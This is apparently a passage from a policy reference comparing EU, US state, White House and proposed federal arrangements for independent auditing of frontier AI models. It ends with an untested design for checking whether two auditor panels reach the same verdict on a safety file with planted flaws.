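Of the existing arrangements, the EU code goes furthest in requiring outside evaluation. Developers who sign it are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. In return, they must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, including after release, unless they cannot find any. That exception is understandable given the shortage of evaluators, but a developer could also avoid outside evaluation by not searching hard for one. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

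California, New York and Illinois center their laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws give outsiders more information, and companies' promises are easier to check once published. But Brundage and colleagues point out that existing regulation contains few substantive safety standards. An auditor might be able to confirm only that a company had followed its own policy, even if that policy was weak.

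Under the faster-moving White House accord, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies also have until January 31 to put minimum internal standards in place, so the auditors may have few standards to audit against in their first month.

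Each of the three US proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. The original version, from July 2026, would have required independent audits and set stricter duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI supported the audit requirement in September (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The revised bill has no binding federal safety standards, which could make it hard to decide when a model is dangerous enough to block.

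The MONITOR Act would require government approval before each release, so a developer could not release a model while a dispute about it continued. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent organizations to evaluate models. Much would depend on who picks the organization for each model, because a developer allowed to choose could look for a lenient one, and the government would then base its decision on the evidence that evaluator had gathered.

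The SAFE AI Act draft would avoid this by putting government evaluators inside the companies to test models before staff used them internally and again before public release. This would cover research models like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three proposals. But government evaluators have their own conflicts of interest, since the government may want the model for its armed forces or to stay ahead of China. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the evaluators might not start until July 2028, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

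Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic has circulated could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. TNW reported that the government would have to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and that evaluators would not need a license. A court hearing protects developers from arbitrary decisions, but evidence of an imminent catastrophe might come too late. Anthropic has promised to rewrite some of the draft.

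### A test of whether reviewers agree

None of these routes would show whether a second reviewer would reach the same decision. Brundage and colleagues recommend measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and having a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access. The design below is this reference's own illustration, and nobody has run it. It adapts the comparison of release committees, based on retired models' files, to outside auditors.

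1. Organizers take the safety file of a retired model and plant ten flaws in it. For example, they count a missing survey answer as a "no" and use results from a different version of the model.
2. Two panels from separate organizations receive identical copies. They know that the file may contain flaws but not how many, they do not confer, and they do not use the same AI model to read it.
3. Each panel chooses to release the model, release it with conditions or delay it. It lists its reasons and marks the ones that decided the verdict.
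4. The organizers lock both answers before anyone discusses them, then compare the verdicts, the reasons and the planted flaws each panel found.

Suppose both panels vote to delay. Panel A found six of the flaws and panel B found five. How useful panel B was depends on how many flaws both panels found.

| | Found by both | Found by at least one | Missed by both | Capture-recapture estimate of all flaws |
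|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panels miss different flaws | 3 | 8 | 2 | 6 × 5 / 3 = 10 |
| Panels miss the same flaws | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 × 5 / 5 = 6 |

If the panels noticed flaws independently, we would expect an overlap of three (10 × 0.6 × 0.5). With an overlap of five, the panels look more consistent, but panel B has found nothing that panel A missed. The estimate of six would also suggest that the panels had found every flaw, and the organizers would not know that four remain if they had not planted the flaws themselves.

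The test would be fairly cheap. Two AAL-1 audits would cost $600,000 to $1.2 million by Brundage and colleagues' estimates, and reading a prepared file should cost less than testing a live model. The organizers would need several files, as in any repeat of Goldman and Katz's experiment, and would have to include sound ones, because otherwise a panel that delayed every model would get every verdict right. An oversight body could require auditors to take the test before accrediting them.
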